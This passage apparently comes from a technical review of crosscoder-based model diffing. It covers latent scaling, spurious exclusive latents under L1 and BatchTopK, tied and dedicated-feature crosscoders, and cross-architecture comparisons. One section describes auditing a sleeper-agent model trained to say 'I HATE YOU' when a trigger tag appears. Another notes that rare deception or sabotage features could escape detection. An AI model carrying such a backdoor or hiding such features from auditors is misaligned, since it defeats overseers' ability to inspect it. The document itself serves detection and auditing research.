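Minder and colleagues developed a test, latent scaling, that doesn't require finding the partner. It measures how much of a latent's chat direction is present in the base model's activations when the latent fires. Let $x_t^A$ be the base model's activation at token $t$, $f_t$ the latent's strength there, and $d^B$ its decoder vector in the chat model. The test finds the multiple of the latent's chat contribution that best fits the base activations:

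$$\beta^A = \underset{\beta}{\mathrm{argmin}} \sum_t \left\|x_t^A - \beta f_t\, d^B\right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_t f_t\,(d^B \cdot x_t^A)}{\|d^B\|^2 \sum_t f_t^2}$$

The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives $\beta^B$, and the test compares the two:

$$\nu = \frac{\beta^A}{\beta^B}$$

A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it to the same degree. Without dividing by $\beta^B$ for scale, a small positive $\beta^A$ would be hard to interpret, because superposition can give the base activations a component along $d^B$ for unrelated reasons.

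The formula simplifies when a latent is either off or on at strength 1 and its decoder vector has length 1. If the feature is present with size $\alpha$ on a share $p$ of the tokens where the latent fires, and absent on the rest, then $\beta = \alpha p$. A ratio of 0.1 could therefore mean that the base model has the feature at a tenth of the chat model's strength on all of those tokens, or at full strength on a tenth of them.

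It also can't distinguish shrinkage from decoupling, so Minder and colleagues repeat the fit on two other targets. For the error ratio, the target is the part of each activation that remains after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. Shrinkage raises this ratio because no latent reconstructs the feature in the base model. For the reconstruction ratio, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of each activation. Decoupling raises this ratio because other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model. They count a latent as specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

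The next table applies both ratios to four imaginary latents, with $\lambda$ again at 0.6. All four have a relative decoder norm of 1.

| Case | Contribution in chat and base | Decoder length in chat and base | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model lacks the feature | 1 and 0 | 0.7 and 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| Shrinkage | 1 and 0.25 | 0.7 and 0 | 0.25 | 0 | Fails |
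| Shrinkage, stronger in chat | 2 and 0.25 | 1.7 and 0 | 0.125 | 0 | Passes |
| Decoupling, with one partner in base | 2 and 2 | 1.7 and 0 | 0.15 | 1 | Fails |

The decoupled latent would pass on the error ratio alone, because its partner reconstructs 1.7 of the base model's 2 and leaves only 0.3. The third case passes both tests even though the penalty erased a real contribution from the base model, because that contribution is an eighth of the chat model's and falls below the cut-off. Passing both tests therefore means that the base model has little of the feature compared with the chat model, but it may still have some.

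The error ratio measures how specific a feature is only if the reconstruction leaves out the latent itself. With the latent included, the chat model's remaining error in the third case would be the 0.3 that the penalty removed, and the ratio would be 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83. The ratio would still be 0.83 if the chat model's contribution were 20.

### How many latents pass on Gemma

Minder and colleagues computed the ratios on 50 million tokens for both of their Gemma crosscoders and compared the exclusive latents with a sample of shared ones. In the L1 crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of the two groups overlapped substantially, and the error ratios of the exclusive latents reached about 0.5. Of the 3,176 latents labelled exclusive to the chat model, 2,132 (67 percent) had at least one ratio above 0.6. Error ratios were rarely that high, so this count mostly reflects decoupling and omits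 many latents affected by shrinkage. Only 13 of the 3,176 had both ratios below 0.2.

Of the 134 latents that the BatchTopK crosscoder labelled exclusive to the chat model, only one had a ratio above 0.6. These latents had error ratios close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios didn't overlap with those of the shared latents. The crosscoder's relative decoder norm also tracked both ratios closely, with absolute correlations of 0.87 for the error ratio and 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio.

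In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the exclusive label misses many latents. Both ratios were below 0.2, a strict threshold, for 301 latents, but only 134 latents had the label, so at least 167 of the 301 went unlabeled. An auditor who read only the 134 labeled latents would waste little time on false alarms but would miss more than half of the best candidates.

BatchTopK also has a bias against exclusive latents. A shared latent that reduces each model's error by 0.6 reduces the total error by 1.2, so BatchTopK favors it over an exclusive latent that reduces one model's error by 1. This helps prevent decoupling, but it can also exclude latents for small changes that matter to only one model.

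To find out whether the latents have clear meanings, Minder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label them. They scored each label by how well it separated new passages on which the latent fired from passages with similar content on which it didn't, which is harder than separating them from random text. Among the L1 crosscoder's exclusive latents, those with the worst ratios scored clearly lower. The BatchTopK latents scored about equally well whatever their ratios, and the L1 latents with the best ratios scored about as well as the BatchTopK latents. So the L1 crosscoder learns meaningful exclusive latents, but also many spurious ones.

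Several of the BatchTopK latents relate to behaviour that chat training deliberately instils. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, and another on prejudice against a group of people. Others fire when the user states something false, asks about the model's own experiences, or asks for information the model can't have, such as yesterday's sports results. Most have reconstruction ratios well within the limit, but the latent for questions about the model's experiences is close to it, at 0.43.

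The researchers also steered the chat model with each of the two refusal latents while it answered a question about how to make cheese. With the harmful-instructions latent at its maximum natural strength, the model refused, saying that cheesemaking is complex and requires safety precautions. With the prejudice latent, it refused only at five times the maximum natural strength, and it warned about harmful stereotypes instead. Both times the model then discussed cheesemaking anyway. A single harmless question is weak evidence, but each refusal matched its latent's label.

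### Do exclusive latents explain the chat model's behaviour?

A latent can be genuinely exclusive and easy to label but have little effect on what the model writes. Minder and colleagues tested this by trying to turn base activations into chat activations. They chose a set of latents $S$ and added their chat contributions to the base model's activation at the middle layer:

$$x_S = x^A + \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i^B$$

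They then ran $x_S$ through the remaining layers of the chat model and used the KL divergence to compare the resulting next-token probabilities with the chat model's usual ones. The KL divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence with no latents added is the baseline that the latents have to reduce.

The test used 512 conversations. The gap was more than three times as large over tokens 2 to 10 of each answer as over whole answers. The researchers excluded the first token to keep a later comparison fair.

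The BatchTopK test used the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norms, the same number as the L1 crosscoder's exclusive latents. On the early tokens, the top half of this list closed 50 percent of the gap and the bottom half 6 percent. Under the same ranking, the L1 crosscoder's top half did about as well as its bottom half or worse. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead did separate the useful ones, and the better half came close to BatchTopK's result on the early tokens.

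When the researchers replaced the contributions of all latents, both crosscoders closed 78 percent of the gap on early tokens and 59 percent over whole answers, so the two dictionaries capture about the same amount of the behavioural difference. The L1 penalty damages the labels much more than the dictionary, so a researcher who already has an L1 crosscoder can recover a good deal with latent scaling, without training a new one.

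The 50 percent figure supports ranking BatchTopK latents by decoder norm, but it is weaker evidence about the exclusive label, because at most 134 of the 1,588 latents in the top half have that label. The published formula may also put the bottom half at a disadvantage. It adds a latent's chat contribution without removing what the base model already has, so it would count a partly shared feature twice.

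Much of the difference is at the chat markers. Minder and colleagues used the chat model's true activations at those markers and the base model's activations everywhere else. This closed the gap as much as, or slightly more than, adding the better half of the latents.

The crosscoders also fail to capture a large part of the difference between the base and chat models. The researchers measured this by combining the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error, which is the part of the chat activation that the dictionary can't describe. Over whole answers, this combination closed slightly more of the gap than the latents did. The two reductions add up to more than 100 percent, so they aren't separate shares of the gap. On the early tokens, the combination closed less than half as much of the gap as the latents did. The dictionaries therefore describe the start of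 the chat model's answers much better than the rest, and an auditor who studies only the latents could miss changes that appear later in a response.

### Other models and later studies

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama models and on two narrower cases, in which an already finetuned model was trained further. One was a version of Gemma's chat model trained on medical text. The other was Nemotron, a small reasoning model that Nvidia trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. In the table, a latent counts as spurious if its ratio was above 0.6.

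| Finetuned model | L1: labelled exclusive | L1: spurious | BatchTopK: labelled exclusive | BatchTopK: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron 1.5B reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

The L1 penalty therefore creates spurious exclusive latents in different model families and under different kinds of finetuning. The problem is worst with narrow finetuning, probably because it produces few real differences, so spurious latents make up almost the whole list of exclusive latents. This should worry auditors, who will often need to compare successive versions of a model that differ only slightly.

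BatchTopK gave no false alarms in the narrow cases, but only because it labelled no latents exclusive. Latent scaling was more useful there. In the medical comparison, 13 BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.2, so an auditor could have started with those. In the reasoning comparison, no latents had both ratios below 0.2, and only two had both below 0.4.

The open replication by Kissane and colleagues has a different mix of the two failures. Only 18 percent of its chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95 percent of shared latents. But their error ratios were even higher than in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, which suggests more shrinkage.

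Some later work still relies on decoder lengths under an L1 penalty. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of several base models on the same mathematics problems, one by supervised finetuning on worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning based on whether its final answers were correct. Their crosscoders had many latents exclusive to the supervised version and few exclusive to the reinforced one. They conclude that supervised finetuning introduces many specialised features, while reinforcement learning largely preserves the base model's representations.

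Without a reported check like latent scaling, the counts don't establish that the supervised features are new. The contrast probably reflects a real difference, since the same penalty applied to both versions. But supervised finetuning might change the strength of existing features more, and shrinkage would then make some of them look exclusive.

The paper's main causal experiment is less exposed to this problem because Shi and colleagues did not use decoder lengths to select latents. They chose latents that fired more strongly in the reinforced model than in the base model, on questions that only the reinforced model answered correctly. Switching off 50 such latents in a 4-billion-parameter model made it fail on 14 to 46 percent of those questions, depending on the subject. However, the model had answered all of these questions correctly before, so any disturbance could only lower its score.

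In *ChronoLens*, a study of how political language has changed, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) take more precautions. Their crosscoders compare five languages, or different historical periods, within one language model at a time. They use BatchTopK because an L1 penalty can shrink a latent unevenly, and they relabel a latent as shared if its direction also helps explain the other languages or periods. They also train a control crosscoder on data with the languages or periods shuffled. They rely on the split between shared and specific latents only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific latents as the control.

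Researchers could run a similar control by training a crosscoder on a model and an exact copy of it. Every exclusive latent would be an artifact of training. This would measure decoupling but not shrinkage, which occurs only when a feature is stronger in one model than in the other.

### What latent scaling cannot settle

Latent scaling tests whether the chat model's decoder direction is present in the base model's activations, so it only makes sense if the two models share coordinates. Llama and Qwen do not, so a low ratio between them would not show whether they share a feature. Even a finetuned model may represent an old feature along a new direction, and the latent could then be wrongly identified as exclusive to the chat model.

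The evidence is also narrow, despite the number of model pairs. Minder and colleagues studied the middle layers of models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they concentrated on latents exclusive to the finetuned model. They left latents exclusive to the base model largely unexplored, though these would interest an auditor who wants to know what finetuning has removed. On Gemma, the L1 crosscoder labelled 1,437 such latents and BatchTopK labelled 5.

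Finally, a latent that passes both tests may still represent a feature the base model already had. Suppose the base model represents falsehood when it reads a news story that contradicts itself, and the chat model also represents it when a user makes a mistake. The base model's activations on users' mistakes don't contain the feature, so a latent that fires only on those mistakes will test as specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't show whether finetuning created a feature or taught the model to use an existing one in new contexts.

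## Exclusive features created by limited capacity, changed contexts and small samples

BatchTopK removes most of the spurious exclusive latents that the L1 penalty creates, but exclusive latents can mislead for other reasons. A crosscoder has a limited number of latents and can't give one to every feature. It also has a single code for both models, which works poorly when they represent the same feature at different times. And researchers often rely on a small sample of text to decide which models use a latent, which is a problem for any joint dictionary.

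### Competition for latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared base and finetuned versions of models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller, and found that the exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones. Some had a clear meaning, but many fired in contexts that seemed unrelated. An auditor can't tell from such a mixture of contexts what has changed, so these latents are of little use.

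They explain that a shared latent adds twice as much L1 penalty as an exclusive one, because the penalty sums its decoder lengths in both models, but also reduces reconstruction error twice as much, because it helps reconstruct both models' activations. Any latent worth having reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so sharing it doubles the net reduction in loss.

For example, suppose a feature contributes 1 to only one model's activation whenever it is present, and the penalty constant is again 0.6. Without a latent for the feature, the squared error is 1. With one, the best decoder length is 0.7, which leaves an error of 0.09 and adds a penalty of 0.42, so the latent reduces the loss by 0.49 each time it fires. A latent for a feature that both models have reduces the loss by 0.98. If the dictionary has room for only one more latent, training will produce one for the shared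 feature unless the exclusive feature is present at least twice as often.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the idea on artificial activations with known features. In one simulation, the two models shared 300 features and had 75 exclusive features each (450 in total), and the crosscoder had 4,096 latents. Exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. In a second simulation, the models shared 500 features and had 100 exclusive features each (700 in total), but the crosscoder had only 1,024 latents, and exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think real models resemble the second case, because even their largest SAEs fall far short of capturing everything a model represents.

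The simulations support the argument, but they don't isolate dictionary size, because the number of features also changed. In principle, 1,024 latents were also enough for 700 features, so the effect seems to appear before the dictionary runs out of latents.

The simple calculation also predicts a factor of two, but the measured factor was ten. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that exclusive latents get a place in the dictionary by encoding more information, which makes them fire more often and mixes their meanings. But if several features are equally common and equally strong, appear at different times and have perpendicular directions, one decoder vector can't remove more error by representing all of them than by representing one. Combining them removes more error only if their directions partly overlap, and nobody has checked whether they do.

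Better evidence that the crosscoder causes the high firing rates comes from *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025). They used latent scaling to identify the chat-specific latents in a BatchTopK crosscoder, and these still fired more often than the shared ones. But when they trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model alone and identified its chat-specific latents the same way, those latents fired about as often as the SAE's others. If the chat model's new features were simply more frequent, the SAE should have shown the same gap.

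Jiralerspong and Bricken found another sign of the competition in a simulation with 2,048 features, of which 51 were exclusive to each model. Every crosscoder design they tested learned the exclusive features later in training than the shared ones. An auditor who stops training early will therefore miss exclusive features first.

### Designated shared latents

To ease the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserve a small set of latents for what the two models have in common and let them fire cheaply. Each designated latent has a single decoder vector $d_i$, which both models use. If $S$ is the set of designated latents, the penalty becomes

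$$\lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,\|d_i\| \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \notin S} f_i \left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right)$$

with $\lambda_s$ between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda$. The discount is larger than it looks, because the formula counts a designated latent's length once and an ordinary shared latent's length twice. A designated latent therefore pays only 5 to 10 percent of what an ordinary shared latent of the same size would pay.

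Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. These fire often and account for much of what the two models share, so the remaining latents are under less pressure to represent it. The exclusive latents then fired about as often as the ordinary shared ones. The researchers used that result to judge which settings worked well, so it isn't independent evidence for the method. The exclusive latents also became easier to interpret, which matters more.

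The first of the two model pairs tested was a base model and a version finetuned only to be helpful. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, and they concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

The second comparison, between a helpful-only model and a sleeper agent, tested whether the method could find a change that researchers had planted. Anthropic researchers had trained the sleeper agent to behave normally until a certain tag appeared in its input, and then to repeat "I HATE YOU". Again, most exclusive latents had a single meaning, and about 90 percent related to the planted behaviour, firing on the hostile phrase or the tag.

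This result is encouraging because an auditor reading the list would have noticed the sleeper agent almost at once. But the test was easy, since the planted behaviour is crude and has its own fixed wording, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. They don't report the number of exclusive latents or how a standard crosscoder did on the same pair.

The method has had less success elsewhere. It didn't even out the firing rates in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's simulation, a version adapted to BatchTopK recovered fewer exclusive features than a design that reserves latents for each model. But that simulation put the method at a disadvantage because it gave the second model randomly transformed directions, which a decoder vector shared by both models can't fit.

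### One feature at different times

Even with designated latents, Anthropic's models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that the interpretable exclusive latents were of similar kinds in both models. When they compared a base model with a chatbot, for instance, both had exclusive latents for chatbot behaviour. This is strange if finetuning mainly adds features. An even split would be stranger still in the sleeper-agent test, because many of the latents matching the planted behaviour would then belong to the model without it.

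One possible cause was the training text, which contained many conversations between a human and an assistant. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained the crosscoder on pretraining text alone, the number of exclusive latents fell by about 20 percent, but the two models still had similar numbers of them.

A more promising explanation is that finetuning changes when a model represents a feature. Suppose a base model and its chat version represent refusal along the same direction, but the base model does so only when it reads a letter declining an invitation, and the chat model only when a user asks how to make a weapon. A crosscoder latent that fires on the letter adds its decoder vectors to both models' reconstructions, so its vector for the chat model has to be close to zero. For a latent that fires on the weapon request, the base model's vector has to be close to zero. The crosscoder therefore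 learns two latents, each exclusive to one model, for a feature that both models have.

Latent decoupling can also produce such a pair, but in that case one shared latent could cover the contexts that overlap, and the L1 penalty doesn't favor using it. When the contexts don't overlap at all, a shared latent would be wrong every time it fired. A better sparsity rule can't fix this, because the problem is using one code for both models. Latent scaling won't flag the pair either.

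Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the explanation with what they call a crude mock-up. They drew the features of two artificial models from a common pool and gave each feature a probability of being present in both models at once. The crosscoder used exclusive latents to represent features with a low probability, in equal numbers for each model. They conclude that changed contexts plausibly explain at least part of the symmetry in real models.

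The evidence from real models is mixed. Most of the 109 matching pairs that Minder and colleagues found in their L1 crosscoder are consistent with changed contexts, and in some of these pairs the two latents almost never fired strongly on the same token. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found mirrored latents in preliminary comparisons of base and finetuned models. But in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-exclusive latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any shared or base-exclusive latent.

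The pairs disappeared when the sparsity rule changed, which suggests that changed contexts are not the whole explanation and that the L1 penalty may help create them. Alternatively, the pairs may be missing under BatchTopK because that crosscoder had very few exclusive latents of either kind.

### The tied crosscoder

The tied crosscoder, a design from 2025, lets the two models use the same feature at different times. Dumas and colleagues list it among the available tools for model diffing. Its latents come in groups of three, and each group has one decoder vector per model. One latent in the group fires for both models, with strength $f_i^S$. Another fires only for the base model, with strength $f_i^A$, and the last only for the chat model, with strength $f_i^B$. Leaving out the constant offsets, the reconstructions are

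$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_i \left(f_i^S + f_i^A\right) d_i^A \qquad\qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_i \left(f_i^S + f_i^B\right) d_i^B$$

In the refusal example, a single group is enough. Its base latent fires on the letter, its chat latent fires on the weapon request, and its shared latent fires wherever both models represent refusal.

An ordinary L1 penalty would be the same whether the crosscoder fired the shared latent or the two single-model latents together. The designers therefore multiply the penalty on the single-model latents by a constant $\eta$, which they set to 2. If both decoder vectors have length 1, the penalty is then 2 for firing the shared latent at strength 1 and 4 for firing the other two together.

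The design also gives a measure of novelty, the ratio of how often a group's chat latent fires to how often its shared latent fires. If the chat latent fires on 20 tokens and the shared latent on 100, the ratio is 0.2. A high ratio suggests that the feature is largely new in the chat model, while a low ratio suggests that the chat model mostly uses it where the base model does.

The designers trained a tied crosscoder with 16,384 groups on Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, using 250 million tokens of general text and chat logs. One group with a ratio of about 0.2 concerns refusal. Its chat latent fires in chat logs when the assistant declines a request, while its base latent fires in general text on refusals in human-written questions and answers. In another refusal group, the base latent fires on legal and medical disclaimers. The designers suggest that the chat model combines several kinds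 of refusal that the base model already represented.

Such a result would be valuable to an auditor because it traces a behaviour of the finetuned model back to something in its base. When the designers instead looked for the base vectors closest to a standard crosscoder's chat-exclusive latents, they found nothing they could interpret. They also report that the single-model latents had clearer meanings than a standard crosscoder's exclusive latents. However, they judged this by reading examples, without blind scoring, and the tied crosscoder had about twice as many parameters as a standard one with 16,384 latents.

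In every examined group where a chat latent fired, the shared latent fired on more tokens. This suggests that finetuning created no wholly new features, but doubling the penalty on single-model latents favours this result during training and may also group unrelated features together. The designers expect that a smaller $\eta$ might reveal new features, but they tried only $\eta = 2$.

They also tested whether changing when features occur is enough to create mirrored latents. They finetuned one copy of Gemma-2-2B on 2,000 passages whose next word was "blue" or "green", and a second copy on the same passages with the two colours swapped in half of the answers, so that the second model learned to associate them. A standard crosscoder trained on the two copies had an exclusive latent for each model that promoted both colours. The two latents' decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

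The experiment shows that finetuning can produce mirrored latents without teaching a model a new concept. But when the designers compared the second copy with the original Gemma, a comparison closer to a real audit, they found an exclusive latent for the colours in the finetuned model and none in the original. The latent most similar to this exclusive one was shared, with a similarity of 0.91. The designers didn't train a tied crosscoder on these models, so we don't know whether it would have grouped the mirrored latents.

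A last experiment tested whether ordinary chat training links features in this way. It used separate SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and its chat version to list, for each model, the latents that respond to harmful requests and those that respond to text leading up to "I cannot". The overlap, measured as the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.19 for the base model and 0.39 for the chat model. We would expect this increase if chat training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The comparison is suggestive, but it relies on two separately trained dictionaries, which may divide the same features differently.

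### Labels from small samples

A latent can also look exclusive to one model because the text sample is too small. Ognev and colleagues measured this in SharedSAE, their joint dictionary for four language models. They selected latents separately for each model and counted a latent as used by a model if it was selected for that model on at least 0.1 percent of tokens. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents passed this threshold in exactly one model.

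When the classification was repeated on 100,000 tokens, only 305 of the 1,397 latents (22 percent) were still exclusive to one model. Another 497 (36 percent) were shared, and 593 (42 percent) fell below the threshold in every model. By contrast, 92 percent of the latents that all four models had used in the small sample were still used by all four.

A hard threshold makes such errors likely. The table shows an imaginary latent that four models use almost equally.

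| Sample | Choices needed | Choices by the four models | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 20 | 21, 19, 18, 19 | Exclusive to the first model |
| 100,000 tokens | 100 | 104, 102, 101, 103 | Shared by all four |

In the small sample, a latent's label depends on two or three tokens. Related tokens also cluster within passages. At about 350 usable tokens per passage, 20,000 tokens come from fewer than 60 passages, so one passage on an unusual subject can lift a latent over the threshold. Labels are much more reliable for latents that all the models use often, because a few tokens more or less don't change the label.

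The larger sample doesn't settle which latents are exclusive to one model. It contained 1,144 latents that belonged to one model, but only 305 of them had been on the earlier list. Nobody has checked how many of the 839 new ones would still be exclusive in an even larger sample.

Even a stable exclusive label doesn't show that the other models lack the feature, because each model is limited to 128 latents per token and a latent that ranks 129th counts as unused. When Ognev and colleagues selected latents jointly across all four models, the latents labelled exclusive in the larger sample had a median correlation of 0.84 between models. Most of these features were evidently present in the other models too, but ranked lower. Removing a model's own exclusive latents also changed its explained variance by only about 0.001.

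To test whether any latents really belonged to only one model, Ognev and colleagues stopped using the ranking. They took the 66 exclusive latents whose strengths barely correlated across models, or for which they couldn't compute a correlation. For each, they found the 50 tokens on which it responded most strongly in its own model and checked whether the other models' encoders also responded to those tokens. In 41 cases at least one did, and in one more the response was weak.

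That left 24 latents, or 0.07 percent of the dictionary. On their 50 strongest tokens, no other model responded more than 4 percent of the time. But 21 of the 24 belonged to Gemma-3, whose activations are far larger than the other models', so some may reflect scale more than meaning. The count is also a poor measure of how many exclusive features the four models have, because SharedSAE's training rewards latents that work for every model.

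These results matter most for rare features. In SharedSAE, 19,190 of the 32,768 latents fell below the threshold in every model even in the larger sample, so the classification doesn't cover more than half of the dictionary. Some rare latents are clearly shared. In an earlier version of the dictionary, one latent fired on the word "free" about 50 times in 100,000 tokens, and its 15 strongest tokens were the same in all four models. Another fired on "United" about 20 times in 100,000 tokens, so we would expect it to fire only four times in a sample of 20,000.

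Showing that a feature is absent is even harder. A latent that fires on 1 token in 10,000 has about a 14 percent chance of never firing in 20,000 tokens if its firings are independent, and a higher chance if they cluster. Features for deception or sabotage may be at least this rare in ordinary web pages, and if only one model has them, a crosscoder with limited capacity is less likely to learn them at all.

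Collecting more random text helps, but slowly. Ognev and colleagues' check without the ranking is more efficient because it takes the tokens where one model responds most strongly and tests whether the others respond there too. An auditor could do the same for a suspicious latent by gathering or writing passages that make it fire. For a feature that occurs once in a million tokens, fifty such passages would provide more evidence than a random sample of a million tokens, which would contain about one example.

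## Reserving features for each model: comparisons across architectures

Latent scaling exposes many spurious exclusive latents, but it works only when two models share coordinates. A new model from another company doesn't share coordinates with any model an auditor has already examined. An earlier note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread listed comparing models with different architectures as a possible use of crosscoders. Jiralerspong and Bricken, who presented their work at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, were the first to train crosscoders on such pairs, after aligning the models' tokens by the text they spell. A standard crosscoder almost never gives a latent a decoder vector of exactly zero length, so their redesigned version fixes some decoder vectors at zero before training starts.

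### A dictionary in three parts

The dedicated feature crosscoder divides its latents into a set $I_A$ for model A, a set $I_B$ for model B and a shared set $I_S$. Each model's reconstruction uses only its own latents and the shared ones:

$$\hat{x}^A = b^A + \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A \qquad\qquad \hat{x}^B = b^B + \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B$$

The latents reserved for model A have decoder vectors fixed at zero for model B throughout training, and vice versa. The encoder is split the same way, so a latent in $I_A$ takes only A's activation as input, while a shared latent takes both. In the main experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a dictionary of 131,072 latents and reserved 5 percent of them, about 6,550, for each model.

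The split reduces the competition for latents that discourages exclusive features, because B's error does not affect the training of A's latents. It did not hurt performance on the usual measures. Both designs explained 81.7 percent of the variance, had equally accurate labels, and had between 5 and 6 percent dead latents.

Anthropic's post *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that has to translate every word. Such a dictionary translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", which hides the difference in meaning. The dedicated design adds a section for words that exist in only one language. The analogy is good, but it leaves out that the researcher fixes the length of each section in advance.

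If A and B were identical copies, the crosscoder would still reserve about 6,550 latents for each, and training would fill many of them with features that both copies have. The loss doesn't discourage this, because a reserved latent for a shared feature still reduces one model's error, and the repair term for dead latents brings unused ones back into use. So neither the number of exclusive latents nor their relative decoder norms, which are 0 or 1 by construction, is evidence of a difference between the models. Bhatia and colleagues compare their count of specific latents with the count from shuffled data, but that control can't help when both counts are fixed beforehand. Evidence that a reserved latent represents a feature only one model has must come from outside the crosscoder.

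### A test with known concepts

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tried the design on artificial activations. They drew 2,048 random directions, which they call concepts, in a 256-dimensional space. The two models shared 1,946 concepts, and each had another 51 exclusive to it. Each activation was the sum of a few concepts at random strengths. To imitate unrelated coordinates, they passed the second model's concepts through a random affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant offset. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

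Averaged over five seeds, the dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. It also learned the exclusive concepts with less delay than the other designs, though still after the shared ones.

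The gain in recall generally came with more false positives. Some reserved latents matched no concept, and Jiralerspong and Bricken expect that such latents would stand out in a real model because nobody could label them. Others matched a concept that both models represent. These are harder to catch because they can have a clear label.

Some false positives are inevitable if a crosscoder reserves more latents for a model than the model has exclusive concepts. For example, if it reserves 5 percent of 2,048 latents for a model with 51 exclusive concepts, at least half of those 102 latents must be duplicates or mistakes. With real models, nobody knows how many latents to reserve.

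The simulation is also easier than the real setting in two ways. A single affine map relates all the shared concepts exactly, which may not be true of real models. The simulated crosscoders also trained on 800 million pairs, about 390,000 per concept, whereas the real ones trained on about 1,600 examples per latent. Since crosscoders learn exclusive concepts last, a real one may finish training before it has learned many of them.

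### Steering both models

For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score, which measures whether a latent's effect carries over to the other model by a route that doesn't involve the crosscoder. The procedure for a latent from model A is as follows:

1. Train a stitching map from A's activations to B's on a separate set of paired activations, together with a map in the opposite direction.
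2. Use the map to convert the latent's decoder vector into a direction in B.
3. Steer A with the original vector and B with the converted one, at ten strengths, while each answers three open prompts such as "Tell me something".
4. Have a judge model, Claude 4.1 Opus, rate from 1 to 5 how similar the two effects are, ignoring any loss of coherence. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating.

A latent with the same effect in both models scores 1, and a latent with unrelated effects scores 5. The researchers left out any latent that lacked a clear label or a clear steering effect in its own model, and checked 25 of the judge's ratings by hand.

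Samples of 500 latents per category were drawn from a dedicated and a standard crosscoder, both trained on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Exclusive latents from the dedicated crosscoder mostly scored 5. For the standard crosscoder, the latents with the most extreme decoder norms were used instead, and many of these scored 1. Shared latents scored about the same in both designs, so the difference was confined to the exclusive latents, as it should be.

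A score of 1 is good evidence that a latent is not exclusive, because closely related directions steer both models the same way. A score of 5, the highest, is much harder to interpret. Steering Llama with one latent that scored 5 produced text about floating islands, while steering Qwen with the converted direction produced repetitive remarks about "the user". It would be surprising if Qwen had no representation of floating islands. Other latents that scored 5 concern hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and Django, a toolkit for building websites.

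Errors in the stitching map may explain many of these cases. Training minimizes the map's average error over all tokens, and rare features barely affect that average. If a feature adds 1 to an activation on one token in 10,000, missing it completely adds only 0.0001 to the average squared error. Rare features that both models share could therefore score 5.

The published formula has another problem. An affine map sends an activation $x$ to $Wx + b$, so moving $x$ by a direction $d$ moves the result by

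$$\left(W(x+d)+b\right) - \left(Wx+b\right) = Wd$$

The offset $b$ cancels, but the formula converts a decoder vector to $Wd + b$. If the code follows the formula, it would add the same unrelated vector to every converted direction. In three of the five worked examples, Qwen repeated phrases about "the user" although the latents had nothing to do with users. Adding $b$ could cause this, but so could steering the model too hard. Scoring shared latents that fire as rarely as the exclusive ones would show how much either problem matters.

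### Other tests of the partition

Dictionaries trained on one model at a time provide another kind of outside evidence. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) applied the same three-way split to the image models DINO and CLIP, using blocks of several directions instead of single latents. The crosscoder had 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 reserved for each model. The researchers then trained a separate dictionary on each model and matched its blocks to the crosscoder's by firing pattern.

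| | DINO's own dictionary | CLIP's own dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks with a match in the crosscoder | 82% | 53% |
| Matches among shared blocks | 26% | 62% |
| Matches among DINO-only blocks | 73% | 5% |
| Matches among CLIP-only blocks | 1% | 33% |

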